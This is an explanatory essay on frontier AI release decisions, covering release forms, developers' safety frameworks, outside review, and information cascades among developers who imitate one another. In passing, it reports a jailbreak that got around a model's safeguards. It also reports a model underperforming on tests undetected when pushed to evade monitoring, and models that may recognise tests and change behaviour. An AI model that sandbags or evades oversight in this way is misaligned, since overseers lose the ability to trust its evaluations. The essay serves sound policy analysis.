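# Release decisions for frontier AI models: following other developers or judging each case

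## What a release decision settles

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, spend heavily to train these models. After training a model, the developer has to decide who outside the company, if anyone, may use it and in what form. The decision is hard because the useful abilities and the dangerous ones are largely the same. A model that finds security flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want to break into it.

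Release means letting people outside the developer use a model, either through a service the developer runs or by downloading it. Governments set some conditions, but the choice stays mostly with the developer. A Californian law, SB 53, requires certain developers to publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law itself, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), states that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care, in proportion to the risks they can foresee.

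A developer can make a release decision by doing what other developers do with comparable models. It can also judge the case on evidence about its own model, its safeguards and the likely effects of the release. People who argue about a particular release often disagree about how much weight each approach deserves, and they often mean different things by "what others do".

### The range of release forms

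*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, lists seven. Public argument tends to sort models into just open and closed. For a developer's decision, five forms are enough to describe most of the options.

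| Form | Who uses the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff and systems | All use | Everything |
| Selected partners | A few organisations of its choosing | Use on its servers, by organisations it knows | Safeguards, terms, any partner's access |
| Vetted users | Applicants who pass a check | Use on its servers, by users it has identified | Safeguards, rules, single accounts |
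| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers, as far as it keeps the data | Safeguards for everyone at once, single accounts, the whole service |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Almost nothing | Only its own later versions |

Each step down the table gives more people access to the model. The developer keeps somewhat reduced control as long as the model stays on its servers, but loses nearly all control once the weights are open. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also draws the critical boundary between hosted models and open weights.

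Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the file that holds them is both information and a working tool. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes separating the two by letting users run the model remotely while the developer keeps the file. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding it. The second set is needed because anyone who can retrain a model can train the restrictions out of it. Withholding only part of the information is a poor substitute. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. Users could not generate any text unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the full working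 model.

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model. Developers can build some into the model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model: classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers), monitoring, identity checks, and security for the weights. These outside safeguards work only while the developer, or someone it trusts, runs the model.

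Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much a host can still do after launch. Anthropic opened the model to the general public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, having learned of a way around the model's safeguards, barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company then trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Service resumed on 1 July. Anthropic could withdraw the model quickly, but it could not remove only the users the order covered, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A host can restrict access selectively only by using what it knows about its users, which is much of the practical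 case for vetting them.

In a release to selected partners, the developer chooses who gets access. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the US government's request. In a release to vetted users, people apply for access and must pass a check. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as requiring organisations to register for the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Under both forms, some access can spread beyond the approved users. Solaiman points out that they can share their screens or passwords, and the weights too if they hold them. In 2022 the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its maker opened the hosted version that was meant to come first.

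Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for download. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer that hosts a model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, but one that publishes the weights cannot. Users can run the published model without the safeguards that surrounded it and can remove its trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Download sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy keeps it. Researchers have also stripped protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further, but the developer can notice such abuse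 and close the account.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. It is also the main argument for staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and makes a new decision at each stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

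The form of a release does not determine how many people it reaches. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers. A free chat page makes a closed model available to far more people, including malicious ones with little technical skill. However, the hardware requirement protects less than it seems to because, as Tse and colleagues warn, one well-equipped group can remove a model's safeguards and republish the result for others to run.

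A developer has the most control over a model when it keeps the model internal, but outsiders then know the least about it. The developer may still use the model itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. Its priorities include secure ways for outside authorities to learn of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. The California Legislature requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An internal model's weights could also be stolen, which would give the thief the model without any of the safeguards around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed cases of stolen weights as of December 2025.

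Developers can also combine forms of access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) uses the term "access regime" for the whole set of permissions that a developer grants to different groups, such as weights for a government safety institute, fine-tuning for trusted researchers and a chat window for everybody else. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026. Alongside Fable 5, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Most of that decision was about who would get the model and with which safeguards, rather than whether to release it.

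### What "other labs do it" can mean

Suppose a developer is about to offer a new model to the public, and an employee defends the plan by pointing out that every competitor already offers something similar. The employee may be giving evidence, appealing to a standard, or making an excuse.

Other developers' releases can be evidence that a new model is probably less dangerous than it looks, either because comparable models have been in public use without serious harm or because rival models can already do what people fear. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5. Its tests found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified once users got past its safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the prompts and access to the models could check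 it. Such evidence can mislead if the rival model is weaker or better guarded, or if nobody looked for the harm.

An appeal to a standard works differently, because developers have agreed on a practice and each should keep to it since it only works if most of them do. For example, a rule that outside testers examine every model before launch protects careful developers from falling behind hasty ones, and it is worth upholding even for a model that would probably pass. Few rules of this kind exist for the release decision itself. Solaiman found no standards body for it in 2023, and Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* describes open-weight releases as resting solely on developers' judgement.

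There is more agreement about procedure. Many developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. Zhang describes these frameworks as if-then commitments. If a model crosses a threshold in, say, biological weapons or hacking, the developer applies safeguards it specified beforehand. These may include withholding the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Such commitments are largely untested under pressure. California's law gives common practice some legal weight by requiring large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards.

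A developer may also cite its rivals' releases as an excuse, when it wants to release because it fears losing customers. Kembery and Reed observe that wider access can bring in paying customers even where it also strengthens malicious users, and Zhang names competitive and geopolitical pressure as reasons a single developer finds restraint hard. Losing ground to rivals is a real harm that a developer may weigh openly, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe. A developer that cites its peers when they release but not when they hold back is probably using them as an excuse.

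### What case-by-case judgement asks

A developer judging case by case starts by asking what the model can do, which safeguards hold when skilled people attack them, who benefits from the release, and whether a narrower release would serve them nearly as well. The developer also asks what its own release changes, given what people can already get elsewhere. This last question concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, calls for "concrete, testable safety criteria" and concludes that a developer should not release a model if it cannot do so safely.

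Case-by-case judgement can also go wrong. Kembery and Reed (2024) found that frontier companies' decisions about access were often "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". A company that judges each case afresh, in private and with revenue at stake, can persuade itself that many poor decisions are justified. Kembery and Reed propose that the developer commit in advance to which tests it will run, for which groups of users, and what results would lead it to grant or withdraw access.

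The same release decision can be right for one developer and wrong for another. In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, have trained models with equal hacking ability, and both are considering general hosted access. Alder has 2 million users, and its safeguards stop 99 in every 100 serious attempts at misuse. Birch has 200 million users, and its safeguards stop 90 in 100. If one user in 100,000 makes one serious attempt, Alder faces 20 attempts and should expect 0.2 successes, so probably none. Birch faces 2,000 attempts and should expect about 200 to succeed.

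The number of users accounts for a factor of 100 in that thousandfold gap, and Birch could fairly reply that its benefits grow with its users too. The other factor of 10 comes from weaker safeguards, which at most leave a few customers less frustrated. If one successful attack can shut down a hospital network, the total number of successful attacks matters more than the rate per user. The calculation also understates Birch's risk, since real attackers try more than once and move to whichever service is easier to fool. Alder may reasonably open its service, while Birch should start with vetted users or repair its safeguards first. If Birch opens because Alder has, it copies Alder's decision without the conditions that made it defensible.

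Birch should still use evidence from Alder's launch in its own assessment. The launch can show which kinds of misuse occur in practice, which attacks succeed, and how much of the worrying capability the public now has regardless of what Birch does. In the procedure described by Tse and colleagues, developers compare a model with existing tools and closed models before publishing its weights, and test it hardest where it outperforms the best closed models. Tse and colleagues also accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on their tolerance for risk, the setting they work in and the form of release.

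Following other developers can also lead a company to judge each case. Safety frameworks are common among developers, and they commit a developer to examining each model before deciding on its release. A company can follow this practice and still release a model in a way its peers have not. In August 2026, Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners worked with it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

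## Assessing the model: capabilities, safeguards and benefits

A developer that judges each case has to find out what its model can do and how much harm a release could cause. The published safety frameworks use different terms but describe much the same procedure. The developer lists its threat models, the specific ways an AI model could cause catastrophic harm. It tests the model's abilities in those areas with the safeguards removed and compares the results with thresholds it set earlier. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, has skilled people try to break them, and estimates the remaining risk. Someone then has to weigh that risk against the benefits, decide whether to release the model, and record the reasons.

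Two frameworks show how developers do this in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, centers on a periodic Risk Report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) centers on two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but still used the old levels three months later. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two areas it tracks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

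### Threat models and thresholds

OpenAI tracks areas where the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table gives shortened versions of the thresholds. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers.

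| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
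| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research at a superhuman level, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must not release a model rated High until the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development as well. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the standards for Critical models, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

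Anthropic sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can help people with basic training make known types, and the second if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would need to create new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and enough skill at subterfuge to sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of their successors. The fourth, for automated research, has the most exact definition. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

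Choosing which threats to assess requires judgement, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose differently. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. OpenAI used to track persuasion but moved it to its usage policies in 2025, saying that the harm did not meet its definition of severe. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called this reason unpersuasive. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be measurable is also awkward, because a danger that nobody can test for yet may be just as large. The company puts capabilities that pose such dangers on a second list, with looser requirements.

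### Testing the model and attacking its safeguards

Developers remove the safeguards for capability tests because a refusal is poor evidence of what a model can do. If a model declines to write an exploit, the tester learns only that the refusal held that time. An attacker who gets past the refusal, or who steals the weights, can use whatever ability the model has. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it should also try fine-tuning. It treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better technique.

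OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory work with human subjects or probing by outside experts. The group does not have to follow the scores, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

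For a model over a threshold, staff then write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could occur, match each with safeguards, report how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. They can argue that malicious users cannot extract the ability, that monitoring will catch such users in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Because of the last argument, the safety case depends partly on how the model is released. A developer whose model is weak at refusing harmful requests may still have a good case for releasing it to a small group of vetted users.

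A safeguard can withstand many test attacks and still be too weak. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get round it and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 in 100, because a safeguard that weak would survive 300 attempts roughly 5% of the time. For Birch, the invented company that faces 2,000 serious attempts at misuse, that rate would mean about 20 successes. Real attackers also share methods and adapt, so they may do better than the testers.

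SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the results show why it helps to examine each layer of safeguards separately. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied one version without biological safeguards, one with only the outer classifiers switched off, and others with all safeguards in place. The fully protected versions refused every request in a test about evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, which meant that the model's own training would have provided almost no protection if the classifiers failed. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before launch.

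A second line of defence matters because the first can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in one of its classifiers had lasted eleven months. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had missed the gap earlier and, after discovering it, retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

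Anthropic's Risk Reports bring such evidence together. For each threat, the company must describe what its models can do, which safeguards it has, how well they work, and how much absolute risk remains. It must admit a significant absolute risk even where other companies' models make its own contribution look small. It must also report where its practice differed from what the previous report described.

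Both frameworks handle benefits much more loosely than risks. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but its policy offers no method for measuring the benefits. The Safety Advisory Group's listed criteria cover capability, harm, safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models, but not benefits. The group can recommend a narrower release, but neither company has to estimate how much of the benefit a narrower release would keep. Release decisions often depend on that estimate. If vetted hospitals and software maintainers would account for most of a model's benefit, the developer has to justify opening it to everyone by what the remaining users would gain.

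### Who decides

At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and make the final decision on any release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Those two bodies have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

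Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. A full Risk Report must have outside review only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

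OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. So in both companies, the person responsible for revenue also makes the final decision on safety, though the board can intervene.

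### How assessments go wrong

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes that it had become difficult to rule out that a model had reached its automated-research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, its best task-based tests in that area had saturated. A developer can then write harder tests, as OpenAI did for Astra's hacking ability, but until it has them, it relies mostly on staff opinion to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

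Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the effect was probably small. Such errors become apparent when someone else gets a much higher score from the same model, which is a good reason to let outsiders run their own tests before launch.

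Better testing technique does not help if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its argument, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A developer might spot the problem in the model's written reasoning or in a gap between test results and behaviour in real use. When a test result may be too low, OpenAI's framework offers the cautious option of assuming a high estimate of the model's ability.

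Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools speed research up dramatically while overall progress stays level or slows, for instance because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. This is reasonable, but the timing could raise suspicion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, later examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July, one week after the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy commits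 it to publishing each new version and logging what changed, and the log explains this revision. The company could reduce suspicion further by also publishing whether its models would have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

The commercial interest of the people who decide is harder to detect in any single case, but it shows in the record over several years. If an assessment procedure never delays or narrows a release, it is probably not influencing decisions. By that standard, both companies' procedures have had some effect, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development.

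### What outsiders made of the assessments

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%, a large improvement for most developers but still only about half the marks. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy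 in February 2026.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim.

The August report rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low, up from very low. Its argument has eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain much of the harm from less severe misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called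 their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

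This agreement should worry Anthropic more than a disagreement about the rating would. A safety case that depends on what models cannot do gets weaker as models become more capable, and METR found the parts that would then have to support it the least convincing. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore can't infer much from a "low" rating for its predecessor.

### Whether this is discretion under another name

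A sceptic could object that even careful assessment constrains nobody, because the developer chooses the threats, designs the tests, decides whether a score counts, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and may rewrite the thresholds. A company could follow every step in good faith and still release what it had planned to all along. A rule based on what other developers do is cruder, but outsiders can at least see whether a company has kept to it.

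The wording of the frameworks gives sceptics grounds for doubt. OpenAI never states what level of remaining risk counts as "sufficiently" minimized, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. The assessors also depend on the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

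Developers answer that they commit themselves in advance. These commitments have some force, but developers have tended to weaken them when keeping them was about to require a sacrifice. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that before 2025 OpenAI ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. It now allows the release of a High model with adequate safeguards. That change is smaller than it sounds, because the old method included re-running the tests on the safeguarded model, whereas the new levels describe ability alone. Anthropic made a larger change. Until February 2026 it promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, but it has since turned the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models was first tested in August 2026,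 when the company found that Astra might qualify as Critical. OpenAI was still defining the security requirements at the time, and it paused some training but continued smaller runs.

Advance commitments are still useful despite these cases. OpenAI had to declare publicly that Astra had reached a threshold because it had put that threshold in writing. But a commitment constrains a developer only to the extent that outsiders can tell when it has been broken. They could check a commitment such as "Vetted users only, until testers go 1,000 attempts without a success", but "sufficiently minimize" is too vague to check.

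Outside review does better in some respects. A finding by SecureBio led to changes in a model before launch. Anthropic prepared revised versions of two reports, one on sabotage and the other on automated research, after METR criticised them early in 2026 (METR's summaries of the sabotage review, 2026, and the research review, 2026). However, METR published its verdicts on the August report in October and November, more than three months after the date of the models that report covered. A review published that late can improve only later decisions.

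Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses these ties and that it shares a research centre with some developers' employees. Gyges is right about authority, since no reviewer described here could have stopped a release. The published record supports the claim that METR lacks independence less well, because METR has repeatedly told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate.

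The terms of access have improved. METR received extensive non-public data for its November review. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced an arrangement that month with METR and three other organisations, including rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Reviewers embedded in a company could comment before a launch, but a developer that wants its assessments believed should settle in writing beforehand whether it must wait for their comments before launching.

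Developers can also publish their reasoning so that anyone can find the mistakes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this has to come before auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would undermine human control, and companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Publication has already revealed facts that embarrass the publisher. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the August document, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. But the publisher also chooses what to leave out, and in METR's October review the omitted examples made the company's monitoring look worse. Publishing therefore works best when an outsider has seen the full version and is free to say how much better the public version makes the company look.

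## What other developers' releases can and cannot show

When a rival publicly releases a comparable model and no disaster follows, a developer learns something about its own model. How much it learns depends on how similar the two cases are and how the rival made its decision. A release based on months of testing adds new evidence, while one made because a third company had released its model adds little to what the industry already knew.

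### When a safety record transfers

Another developer's clean record applies only to the model it released, with the safeguards, access rules and users that model had at the time. Before relying on that record, a developer should check whether the two releases match in capability, safeguards, form of release, users and time in use.

To compare its model's capabilities with a rival's, a developer has to use tests of the dangerous skill itself, because two models can be equally good at general reasoning but differ widely in their ability to find software flaws. The developer usually can't find out what the rival's model can do without its safeguards, because it has access only as a customer.

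Models that compete for the same customers can have quite different safeguards. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reported in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at keeping to their standing instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. On questions designed to provoke invented answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more. All these models are now old, but a developer that assumed its model's safeguards matched a competitor's would have overestimated some and underestimated others.

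Even a direct test of both models can mislead. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people who had found ways to trick particular models. OpenAI replayed these conversations to other models, but warned that those models might have weaknesses the replay would not reveal. If a developer's own model resists every attack known to work on a rival's, the developer has mostly learned that the two models have different weak points.

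A hosted model's safety record depends partly on the host's safeguards, so it is weak evidence that publishing a model's weights would be safe. An open-weight model's record is better evidence about a hosted service. If people have had an equally capable open-weight model for a year without any known serious harm, a monitored service is probably even safer, although harm from downloaded weights is easier to miss.

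Another developer's release is a useful guide only if its users are similar in kind as well as in number. A developer that gave its model to a hundred hospitals chose them partly because it expected them to behave well, so their good behaviour can't be used to predict how the public will behave.

It is easy to overrate time in use as evidence that a model is safe, because serious misuse is rare and takes time to prepare and to discover. If a release leads to one serious incident a year on average, there is still a 78% chance that three months will pass without one. If investigators trace only half of such incidents to the model, the chance that they trace none to it in three months is 88%. Three months without a known incident are therefore only weak evidence that the release is harmless. Some problems also go undetected unless someone is looking for them. A competitor, for example, would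 have had no reason to suspect the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier.

Evidence of harm from a rival's model is easier to apply to a developer's own model than a clean record is. A clean record is reassuring only if all five conditions roughly hold, whereas one confirmed attack using the rival's model proves that a route to harm exists. The developer then has to explain why its own model doesn't offer the same route. If the developer learns of the attack after relying on the rival's record, it should redo its own assessment.

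### How imitation hides information

Even where the conditions hold, a run of releases can look like far more evidence than it is, because of what economists call an information cascade. People sensibly follow those who decided before them and set aside what they know themselves, so later people learn nothing from their decisions.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people choose between them in turn. The information they all share puts the odds that A is better at 51 to 49. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first, and picks A. The second person has a tip for B, but it cancels out the first person's, so she falls back on the shared odds and also chooses A. The third person realises that the second would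 have chosen A whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing from her choice. His own tip for B also only cancels out the first person's, so he chooses A too, as does everyone after him. All hundred eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

Everyone in the story chooses sensibly, but the second person's choice does harm because it hides her tip from everyone behind her. Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third person would have gone to B, and so would the rest.

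Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such herds are wrong. Applied to AI, their setup has developers with comparable models decide in turn whether to release. Release is either harmless for all of them or harmful for all of them, with even odds at the start, and withholding a harmless model is as bad as releasing a harmful one. Each developer runs its own tests, which are right 70% of the time. It can see what earlier developers decided but not what their tests found. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

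1. The first developer does what its tests recommend.
2. If the second developer's tests agree with the first decision, it decides the same way. If they disagree, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both released, the third releases even when its own tests found danger. The second release may have been only a lucky toss, but the two together still outweigh one bad result, leaving a 57% chance that release is harmless.
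4. The fourth developer knows that the third would have released regardless. It is in the third's position and also releases, and the cascade has begun.

Two decisions to withhold likewise start a cascade of withholding. If the first two developers make different choices, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

Suppose release is harmless. The first two developers both release with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 0.595. They both withhold with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they split and the process restarts, so developers eventually settle on the right decision with probability 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%, and on the wrong one about 25% of the time. The chances of a right or wrong decision are the same if release is harmful. The table compares this accuracy with what developers could achieve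 by sharing their test results and following the majority.

| Basis of the decision | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|
| One developer's own tests | 30% |
| A long line of developers imitating one another | 25% |
| Three developers' tests, shared | 22% |
| Nine developers' tests, shared | 10% |
| Twenty-five developers' tests, shared | 2% |

Imitation is a little better than relying on one's own tests, which is why sensible people find it tempting. But three developers that share their results do better than any number of developers that imitate earlier ones. Once two releases have started a cascade, an observer should be 75% confident that release is harmless, and a hundred more releases should not raise that figure.

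### How far AI developers fit the model

AI companies don't fit several of the model's assumptions, and these differences make herding less of a worry in some ways and more of a worry in others.

Developers publish test results as well as release decisions, and anyone can try a rival's hosted model. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, if test results are visible, a long enough run of contrary findings can turn the herd around. However, companies also restrict what others see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Even if that fear is justified, each finding deleted from an evaluation leaves developers closer to seeing only one another's decisions.

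Developers also learn how earlier releases turned out. A small amount of new information can break a cascade, because the cascade rests on the evidence of the first one or two deciders, however many have followed them. Bikhchandani and colleagues modelled a line of a thousand deciders whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. With no public information, the line ends in the right cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one extra result becomes public along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten. This is a strong argument for AI developers to publish their evaluations, including inconclusive ones.

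That result assumes that people follow others only to learn from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that comes from sanctions, or from choices that become more beneficial when others make them too. These kinds of conformity become harder to change as more people join. If a developer follows its rivals in releasing a model because it is losing customers, another company's worrying test result may not change its mind.

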